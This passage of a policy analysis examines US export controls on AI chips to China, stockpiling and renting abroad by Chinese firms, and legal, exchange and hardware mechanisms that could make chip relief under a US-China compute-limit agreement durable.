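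Of the three bills, the MATCH Act probably threatens Beijing's plans most. Its restrictions on machines and repairs would slow the Chinese factories that are supposed to replace American suppliers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly block chips that China was not receiving, because Chinese regulators were already turning away most H200s and Washington had never sold China Blackwell chips. Beijing will have an early chance to respond, because its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls expires on January 10, 2027, perhaps only weeks after the defence bill becomes law.

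## Stockpiling and dual-sourcing by Chinese AI firms, 2022–2026

Chinese AI companies have no say over US export rules, so they spend money to protect themselves. Since 2022 they have rushed to buy Nvidia chips before expected bans, paid for a second set of suppliers at home and rented computing power abroad. They lose money if they overestimate or underestimate how long access will last, so their spending is useful evidence of what they expect.

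### The orders of 2023

By August 2023, ten months after the first chip controls, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, linked the orders to fears that the Biden administration would ban the A800 too. About $1 billion of the chips, including about 100,000 A800s, were for delivery that year, and $4 billion were for 2024.

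Nvidia played this down, pointing out that internet and cloud providers often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). A large order is therefore not always a stockpile, and four companies of this size could plausibly have used 100,000 chips within a year.

Chinese firms were right to fear tighter US export controls, but ordering early gave them little protection. BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023, before Nvidia could deliver most of the chips due in 2024.

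### A year's supply of H20s

The companies started preparing earlier for limits on the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began in 2024, according to a Nikkei Asia story carried by KrASIA. They asked Nvidia for about a million of the chips, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimated that Nvidia had shipped about as many H20s in all of 2024, also for about $12 billion.

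Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* put Chinese orders for the H20 at $16 billion or more in the first three months of 2025. That was more than five times Nvidia's average quarterly H20 sales in 2024, which were about $3 billion.

Some of this was ordinary demand. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* connects the surge to Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose cheap models had just become popular, and smaller companies in healthcare and education were buying servers to run them. But that popularity does not explain why three companies wanted a year's supply of chips by May, when some of China's AI data centres stood unused. Fear of a ban aimed at the H20 is a better explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* suggests that companies were trying to buy before the diffusion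 rule took effect, but the H20 was too weak for that rule to cover.

The ban came in April, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month were only about $1.6 billion above the 2024 quarterly average. At the 2024 rate of purchase, the extra chips would have lasted about seven weeks. The companies may have stockpiled more in late 2024, but they had plainly failed to get the year's supply they wanted.

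| Chip | Reported orders | Deliveries before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and others, August 2023 | About $5 billion | About $1 billion due in 2023 |
| H20, January–March 2025 | At least $16 billion | $4.6 billion in the quarter to April |
| H200, 2026 | More than 2 million chips | About 89,000 by late October (estimate) |

Orders greatly overstate the reserves China built. Nvidia's production limits what buyers can accumulate, and in 2026 Beijing's import restrictions limited it further.

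### What the buying reveals about expectations

A company may stockpile even if it thinks a ban is unlikely. Suppose keeping a spare chip for a year costs 30% of its price, in interest and lost value as better chips appear. Suppose also that a company without the chip when a ban came would have to pay three times the normal price, as buyers of H200 servers on the mainland did in 2026. Buying early would then save twice the chip's normal price, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a ban during that year were above 15%.

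That is below the 22% yearly risk of revocation that China could tolerate in the original break-even example, so a company could sensibly hoard chips even while the US promise was reliable enough for a compute deal. The surges of 2023 and 2025 show that buyers took the danger seriously, but not that they thought American relief was worthless.

Before the November 2026 rule, Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). It evidently expected some form of access to last another year. But a one-year budget doesn't show what Tencent expected over the four or five years that matter for a compute limit.

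### Huawei's stock of parts

Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled components for the same reason. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million AI chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite US controls. It also estimated that Huawei had accumulated up to 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, before Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

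Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies and eight memory stacks. The stockpiled memory would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, and the stockpiled dies for about 1.45 million if Huawei used none of them in simpler products. The stockpile gave Chinese factories time to improve, but once it runs out, Huawei's output depends on what those factories can make.

### Running two kinds of chip

Most large Chinese developers now use Nvidia and Chinese chips side by side. Their engineers usually write models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that runs each calculation through a small program called a kernel. Nvidia's kernels run on its CUDA platform, and Huawei's run on its own platform, CANN. PyTorch works with both, so a model built from standard parts needs few changes to switch between them. But leading developers write many of their own kernels to get more speed from Nvidia chips, and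 someone has to rewrite, tune and test each one for Huawei chips.

Inference is easier than training to move between US and Chinese chips. A finished model is a file of numbers that either kind can load, and a small group of chips can handle a user's request on its own. If one group fails, the operator sends the request to another. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so a single fault can stop them all. Mixing brands in one run also leaves the faster chips waiting for the slower ones.

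The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The company reportedly went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

Switching chips takes more than rewriting kernels. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the shape of the model matters more than CUDA. DeepSeek divides its models into many specialised sections, called experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. It chose the experts' dimensions to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the models run well on Hopper but poorly on Google's TPU, which Patel considers an excellent chip. He was not discussing Huawei, but a model designed for Hopper could easily have similar trouble on Huawei's chips. A developer that designs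 its next model around Huawei's chips should likewise find it harder to return to Nvidia.

After Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, the three largest buyers began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's sources.

| Company | Chinese suppliers expected to gain | The company's stake in them |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame, with Huawei still the largest domestic supplier | Backs Enflame |
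| Alibaba | T-Head | Owns T-Head |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, alongside Huawei and Cambricon | Designs its own chips |

Tencent was considering moving up to half of its spending on buying and renting Nvidia hardware. All three companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule before settling on an amount.

They may also struggle to spend the money. Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and some "domestic" chips depend on foreign factories. Udinmwen (2026) reported in July, in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, that Qualcomm, an American company, was helping ByteDance find a manufacturer. The November rule then made it harder for foreign factories to accept such work. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS presumes an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and that the rule leaves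 manufacturers fewer ways to show otherwise. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards processes more than a decade old. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own design can therefore still lose its supply because of a US government decision.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Renting gave Chinese developers access to chips that neither government would let them import, including Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip.

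Supply was already tightening in early November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to come from customers outside China, and that a rack of B300s was selling for $2.8 million on the black market. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, November 12, 2026) reports that after the scandal around Jensen Huang broke, Chinese companies expected new curbs and contacted operators in Southeast Asia to reserve capacity. One major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in chips.

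BIS announced its rule on remote access three days later. Large sites already serving Chinese customers need a licence by February 17, 2027, so a company that rushed to start using such a site on November 12 may have gained only about three months of access. Rented capacity works poorly as a stockpile because the customer keeps nothing when access ends.

Suppliers then went further than BIS required. By late November, some sellers were refusing to supply chips to any operator that would rent even part of its capacity to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Operators put thousands of B300s up for sale, and the rental price fell about 7% in a month, to $7.19 per chip an hour. Renting 10,000 chips around the clock at that price would cost about $630 million a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion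 in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article also describes delays at Z.AI, another developer, but they are weaker evidence of the effect of losing overseas chips. Z.AI's flagship model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The loss of rented chips threatened to add to that delay.

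SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond by training models at home and running the finished models abroad. A company could spread inference over small, separate sites that fall below the rule's size threshold, whereas training a large model needs far more chips linked together. This would reverse the usual division of work and leave Chinese chips to do the training, which is the task they do worst.

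### How stockpiles change the bargain

A reserve of American chips would make a temporary promise more valuable to China. If Beijing used the relief to build up *s* extra years' supply, the break-even condition would become

*v*(*L* + *s*) > *c*(*L* + *k*).

In the original example, a one-year reserve of chips would cut the time that relief must last from 4.5 years to two. A six-month reserve would cut it to 3.25 years, and the seven weeks' supply of extra H20s from early 2025 would cut it only to about 4.2. The calculation overstates how much a stockpile helps China, because stored chips lose value as newer ones appear.

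A compute limit would restrict stockpiling, since inspectors would presumably count stored chips as well as those in use. China could hold spares only if the limit left room for them or the deal exempted chips in sealed storage, as the Iran deal exempted surplus centrifuges.

Washington would have reasons to object to a reserve that protects Beijing against a broken American promise. The main way the United States could punish a Chinese breach would be to stop selling chips, but with a year's supply in hand, China could break the limit and keep expanding while its own factories caught up.

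The chips China already has are another difficulty, because a limit needs an agreed starting point. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, around ten times the number of licensed H200s sold by late October. The estimate leaves out the chips Nvidia designed for China, as *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes.

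Server prices in trade statistics are strong evidence of large-scale smuggling. Servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, but the total is uncertain because the customs category also includes unrestricted servers and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data. China also records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China lists where a product was made while Taiwan lists its first destination, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures.

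If China declared two million chips and accepted a freeze at that number, but had another million that inspectors did not know about, its real computing power would be 50% above the limit on the day the freeze began. Negotiators would also have to decide whether chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia count against China's total. If those chips did not count, Chinese companies could avoid the limit by moving abroad, even to the United States, where Nanos and colleagues say they may still legally build data centres and use them from China.

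A freeze based on existing stocks would also reward the companies that bought the most chips before it began. Once companies heard that talks were serious, they would have a reason to repeat the rush of 2025 and order as many as they could.

### Would the money return to Nvidia?

The companies' caution about their 2027 budgets suggests that much of it would. They preferred Nvidia until November and are delaying a final decision until they know how Washington will enforce its rule. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

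Lasting relief would probably restore spending on US chips for training first, since that is where Chinese chips are weakest, and more slowly for inference. By then, developers would have paid to adapt their software to Chinese chips and perhaps shaped their models around them. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would still have their own chip businesses to support, and Beijing might keep demanding that they buy domestic products.

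But Nvidia's return need not take many orders from Chinese chipmakers. Three of AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and Alibaba has said it may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. The companies are cutting back partly because Chinese factories cannot make up the shortfall in chips. While that shortage lasts, more American chips would mostly go into data centres that would not otherwise be built, unless a compute limit forced Chinese and American suppliers to compete for space in the same data centres.

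## Ways to make chip relief durable

Stockpiles give Chinese companies some protection against a cut-off, and the two governments could write similar protection into a deal. They could make relief harder to withdraw, which would lengthen *L* in the break-even calculation, or reduce what China loses when relief ends.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight published proposals for AI agreements. All of them restrict or check how states obtain and use chips, which is a separate question from how a supplier could commit itself to keep supplying them. Unless a source is named, the legal and exchange devices in this section are inferred from precedent and the break-even example, not taken from published proposals.

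### Treaties, statutes and notice periods

The main legal forms differ in what they need from Congress and in who can end them.

| Device | What it needs from Congress | How it could end | Doubts it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, and probably a statute to carry it out | The president withdraws, or a later statute overrides it | The president and his successor, in part |
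| Agreement approved by statute | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Congress repeals it, or officials use a power it left untouched | The president and his successor; Congress only while a president would veto repeal |
| Published licence exception | Nothing under current law | BIS amends its rules | None firmly |
| Required notice | Nothing if BIS offers it, a statute if BIS is to be bound | Officials shorten or ignore the period | None, but it reduces the damage |

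A treaty is the hardest option to obtain and may not be the safest. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, so BIS might keep applying its old rules. A president could also withdraw from the treaty without a Senate vote, as Carter and George W. Bush did with other treaties.

Congress usually approves trade agreements by ordinary statute, and it could do the same for chip relief. The statute would have to require BIS to license any buyer that met listed conditions. It would also have to restrict is-informed letters, Entity List additions and revocation without notice, and let exporters challenge BIS in court. Even then, a president could declare a national emergency and block the same sales, so the statute would need to limit emergency powers too.

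This protection would limit Washington's freedom to respond quickly to new intelligence or better chips. Beijing would have to accept a public debate in Congress, where members would probably add conditions, as they did to the Soviet trade agreement. Even if a statute required BIS to issue a licence, Nvidia would not have to use it.

No legal form of chip relief can bind a later Congress. The Constitution gives every Congress the same power to legislate, so a later Congress could repeal the relief even if the law granting it declared it permanent. A later Congress could also override a treaty in American courts by passing a conflicting statute, because the courts apply the more recent of the two.

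One of the leading cases on this point concerned a promise to China. In an 1880 treaty, the United States agreed that Chinese labourers already in the country could come and go freely. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for about 12 years, left for a visit home in 1887 with an official certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates on October 1, 1888, while he was at sea, and officials turned him away a week later. The Supreme Court accepted that the new law contradicted the treaty but upheld the law.

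Congress can at least make a reversal expensive. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages to savings institutions after Congress ended an accounting treatment regulators had promised them by contract. A chip contract could entitle buyers to compensation if the US ended relief even though China had kept its side of the deal. But money would not replace the chips, and few members of Congress would want to vote for possible payments to Alibaba.

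A licence exception currently needs no vote in Congress, but the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid general licences for advanced chips sold to China. If the final defence bill has similar wording, even an exception might need a new law.

AI Frontiers has proposed a formula that would suit an exception or a statute. It would peg the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, to preserve a fixed American advantage. Beijing would not have to renegotiate for each new generation, and anyone could see when Washington had departed from the formula. But if a compute limit cut Huawei's orders and slowed its progress, the chips that China could import would stop improving too. Under a compute deal, it would make more sense to peg exports to American chips, for example at two generations behind Nvidia's best.

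A notice requirement would still let Washington end relief, but it would give China time to prepare. Suppose Washington had to give a year's notice, and China's limit ended on the day of notice. China would receive chips for another year while it rebuilt. In the original example, China would gain if notice came after more than two years. If the limit stayed in force until deliveries stopped, notice would have to come after more than three and a half years for China to gain.

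Presidents have not always respected notice periods set by Congress. In December 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before the government gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave formal notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The administration did observe the six months' notice required by the treaty itself. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the notice period should be in the chip agreement as well as in domestic law.

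BIS would object that a year's notice would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. The agreement could address this by capping deliveries during the notice period at the previous year's rate.

### Chips in advance, in storage and by instalment

Chips that have already arrived answer all three doubts at once. BIS cannot revoke them, a new Congress cannot ban them, and Nvidia cannot decide against shipping them. Suppose China received chips worth 10, a full year of relief, before its limit began. The break-even condition would become

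10 + 10*L* > 6(*L* + 3),

and relief would have to last two years instead of 4.5.

| Arrangement | Relief must last more than | Highest tolerable yearly chance of revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 years | 22% |
| Relief worth 10 paid at the start | 2 years | 50% |
| Cost persists for one year instead of three | 1.5 years | 67% |
| Both changes | Any duration is enough | Any |

Delivering chips in advance has a weakness that the table does not show. Once China has those chips, they no longer give it a reason to comply. If China quit the day after delivery, it would keep the full 10 and have nothing to rebuild. Staying would be better for China only if relief lasted more than 4.5 years, the same threshold as before. With relief expected to last three years, China would gain by signing, but it would gain more by quitting right after delivery. Washington would see this and refuse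 to deliver the chips first.

A third country could hold the chips instead. Chinese companies would buy them, and the third country would release them to China if Washington ended relief even though China had kept to its limit. If China broke the limit, the third country would sell them elsewhere. Because China would lose its claim to the chips by cheating, two years of relief would be enough to make both signing and complying worthwhile.

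Stored chips lose value as they age. If the reserve lost 30% of its value each year, relief would have to last about 3.9 years. To hold that figure near two years, the custodian would have to keep exchanging old chips for new ones. Leaving a year's supply idle during a shortage would also be expensive, and the two governments would have to agree on who paid.

The harder problem is that the chips remain under American jurisdiction abroad. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, BIS can penalise foreign companies that resell them, because "the law follows the goods". A custodian in Switzerland or Singapore would therefore need American permission to send the chips to China, just when Washington had decided to stop supplying them. Qatar held Iran's $6 billion on similar terms in 2023 and gave way to American pressure. Washington would have to issue the permission when the chips went into storage,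 and a statute would have to protect it from revocation.

Delivering the chips in instalments avoids the need for a custodian. China would accept a loose limit at first and tighten it as chips arrived, and inspectors would confirm each step before the next delivery. Neither side would ever have given much more than it had received.

The original example makes China's recovery take three years even if the limit has lasted only a month. Under a gradual limit, the recovery time would grow with the time already served. If each year under the limit added a fraction *a* of a year to the recovery, the condition would be

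*vL* > *c*(*L* + *aL*), or *v* > *c*(1 + *a*).

Whether China gains does not depend on how long relief lasts. With *v* = 10 and *c* = 6, it gains if each year under the limit adds less than eight months of recovery.

Small steps lose some of their value if each one becomes an occasion for new demands, as the two-month renewals of the present truce have. To prevent this, the agreement could make each delivery automatic once the inspectors had reported, without a further decision by either government. Setting a final instalment in advance is also risky, because after it Washington would have no more chips to withhold and China would have none to wait for. An open-ended schedule would avoid this problem.

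### Limits that end when the chips stop

The 4.5-year figure assumes that China's limit ends on the day relief does. If Beijing first had to spend a year proving that Washington had broken the deal, it would remain bound by the limit for another year, and relief would have to last six years. An automatic lapse removes that delay. It places little burden on Washington while Washington keeps its promise, and no American official can undo it, because China would stop complying under terms both sides had signed.

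If the limit lapsed only when BIS revoked a licence, Nvidia's halt in November 2026 would not have released China from it. A trigger based on deliveries would cover such a halt. The limit could also loosen in proportion to any shortfall in deliveries. If Nvidia shipped half of what the schedule required and the cost of the limit also fell by half, China would again need 4.5 years of relief. If the full limit stayed in place, no duration would be enough.

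Beijing could abuse such a trigger by refusing imports and then claiming a shortfall. The count should therefore cover chips offered for delivery at the Chinese border, whether or not customs officers let them in. Washington would still bear risks it does not control, such as an earthquake in Taiwan that stopped production.

A lapse frees China from the limit but does not restore the time it lost. To cut the persisting cost from three years to one, the deal would have to let China recover faster. It could cap the number of chips in operation but not chip production, with surplus chips kept in sealed, inspected storage. Chinese companies could also keep building data centres and power supplies but leave them idle. If the idle capacity raised the yearly cost of the limit from 6 to 7, relief would have to last about 2.3 years, barely half the original figure.

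This would give Washington less warning time. If China could recover in one year, it could also break out in one year, much as Iran did with its stored centrifuges. American negotiators would have to decide whether to grant chip relief in exchange for a limit that China could abandon so quickly.

### Rare earths as a penalty

China can already punish the United States for withdrawing relief. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how China's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals turned export controls into "a two-way leverage contest". A deal could make the threat explicit by having China suspend named controls while relief lasted and allowing it to restore them if Washington withdrew relief without a verified Chinese breach.

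This would ease doubts about the president and his successor better than a signed agreement could, since any president would face the same shortage of magnets. It would have less effect on Congress, whose members can vote for restrictions and blame the White House for the consequences, and almost none on Nvidia.

Cutting off rare earths becomes a weaker penalty as American manufacturers find other suppliers, and Beijing may already be weakening it by keeping shipments low. After the September 2026 summit, the White House was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). If supplies are short while the truce holds, a president has less to lose by ending it.

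Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to either strict controls or open trade. If that forecast is right, rare earths would protect China from the strictest controls but would not secure the relief it wanted.

### Registries, location checks and inspections

The technical devices come from published work, and most of them check China's conduct. They could still make relief last longer by helping a president show critics in Congress that China is complying.

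A cap on total computing power needs less technology to enforce than many other AI agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concludes that tracking chips through the supply chain would be enough. A registry would give each chip an identity and record its movements from the factory to the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as achievable in the near term and physical inspections as possible now. It also rates location checks based on signal delay as achievable in the near term. These would need a few dozen reference servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

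Avellar and Grunewald rate three of their ten methods as highly effective: inspections, delay-based location checks, and random return requests, in which the buyer must send back chips at short notice. They also describe how an inspection can fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of shipping servers to China and leaving dummies with copied labels and serial numbers in their place. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They advise inspectors to test whether the machines run.

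Such methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that outsiders could detect most data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a size that draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. A site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might still escape notice if a government were hiding it.

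How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Under a cap equivalent to two million H100s, one with 100,000 would put China 5% over, which Washington might tolerate. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the smallest that satellites reliably find. Monitoring at that scale would have to depend almost entirely on tracking the chips themselves.

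Beijing cares as much about who receives the information as about how inspectors collect it. At a House hearing in June 2025, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act said it would make American companies "alert the government when they detect diversion" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Avellar and Grunewald likewise designed their methods for BIS, exporters, or auditors that BIS would accredit. A registry run this way would give American officials a list of Chinese buyers they could penalise.

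A compute deal would need a registry that both governments could read and inspectors whom both had approved. Any chips China was asked to return should go to a laboratory in a third country, so that China would not have to send them to a government it feared might keep them. Some preparation is under way outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, argues for developing verification methods that both countries can trust, though it cautions that the methods vary in maturity.

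### Chips with a lock

Some researchers would go beyond checking and build the limit into the chip. In one design, a chip needs a new cryptographic licence periodically and drops to 1% of normal performance if none arrives. Aarne and Petrie describe a broader system, in which a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof case monitors the AI chip and can block forbidden uses.

A lock would make it safer for Washington to sell chips in advance, but it would defeat Beijing's purpose in having them. An imported chip protects China only because it keeps working after relief ends. If Washington could switch off the chips China received at the start, the required duration would rise from two years back to 4.5. It would be longer still if chips imported later also stopped working.

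Aarne and Petrie recognise that if one bloc made the guarantee processors for the other's chips, it could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest fitting each chip with two processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. This would stop either side from secretly letting its own chips break the rules. But it would not protect China from a shutdown, because the American processor could lock the chip by producing a different output.

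Their other remedy deals with shutdowns more directly. Several states could each issue operating licences, and a licence from any one of them would keep a chip running. Washington could then disable Chinese chips only if every other licensing state agreed. If China were one of those states, it could always license its own chips, so the lock could no longer be used to enforce anything against it. Otherwise, China would need at least one of the others to resist American pressure, and countries that rely on the United States for defence would be poor candidates.

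Aarne and Petrie also propose a minimum level of computing access that nobody could revoke. Small clusters would always work, and approval to run a particular finished model could be permanent. This would address Beijing's apparent worry about inference, since Chinese users would keep the services they relied on even if new training stopped. They even consider a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power. This would deter Washington from revoking relief, but it is hard to imagine Congress giving Beijing the power to shut down American data centres.

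Locks are also years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, then another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. That is at least five and a half years, longer than relief has to last in the original example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter timeline for one version of the guarantee processor, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. Even so, a deal in 2027 would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and serial numbers. Aarne and Petrie's own analysis suggests that a deal to cap total compute could continue to rely on them.

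### Would durable relief give up American leverage?

Many American officials would oppose all of these devices on principle. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that strong controls on AI chips and chip manufacturing equipment "should not be up for negotiation" (quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China*, 2025). Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the United States and its allies had a substantial lead in computing power, which would probably decide the AI competition with China. On this view, a president who makes relief hard to withdraw gives up his best means of punishing China if it cheats.

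In one Rhodium Group scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers but blocks smuggling and unregulated rentals. The American lead would fall from seven times China's computing power in 2027 to five times in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or three times if it grows well. Under strict enforcement, the 2030 lead would be 17 times with slow growth and five times with strong growth, though a compute limit on rentals would recover some of the difference. Renting also gives Washington the most leverage and Beijing the least assurance, because a Chinese company keeps no chips if the provider closes its account.

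The objection applies most strongly to chips delivered in advance with no conditions, and less to relief that Washington can withdraw for a defined and verified breach. As Schelling argued of threats in general, threatening a cut-off encourages Beijing to comply only if complying would prevent it. Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of throttled trade to reach a deal. The same threat could also help enforce the deal, if Washington reserves it for violations.

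The agreement would have to define a breach, for example as operating more than 5% above the cap or refusing inspectors entry for 30 days, and specify who decides whether one has occurred. If Washington decided alone, it could withdraw relief as easily as it can now. If Beijing had a veto, it could block any finding of a breach. A panel with a majority from other countries would avoid both problems, although each government would worry that the other could influence some of the panel's members.

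The Iran deal offers a partial model. Any participant could allege serious non-compliance, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use a veto to stop them from returning. Washington tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it to restore sanctions in 2025. The procedure protected governments that suspected Iran of violations but gave Iran no comparable protection. For chip relief, the default could be reversed, with deliveries continuing unless the panel confirmed a breach.

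Washington could pause deliveries for up to 90 days while the panel deliberated, then send the withheld chips if the inspectors found nothing. In the original example, China would lose about 2.5 from a 90-day pause. The panel would also make mistakes. If false findings ended relief in 5% of years, they would use up almost a quarter of the 22% risk that China could tolerate, leaving less room for the risk that a president changes his mind.

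The two governments currently have no obvious forum for such a dispute. They set up a Board of Trade in September 2026, but it covers only selected trade issues, according to Wu. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents the same month but excluded chip export controls from it (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Washington might stop sales for reasons unrelated to the compute limit, such as a war over Taiwan. No president would promise to keep shipping chips during such a war, and nobody in Beijing would believe that promise. The deal could instead let either side leave on security grounds and set the consequences in advance. If Washington left, China's limit would end the same day, the custodian would release the stored chips, and the chips already in China would keep running.
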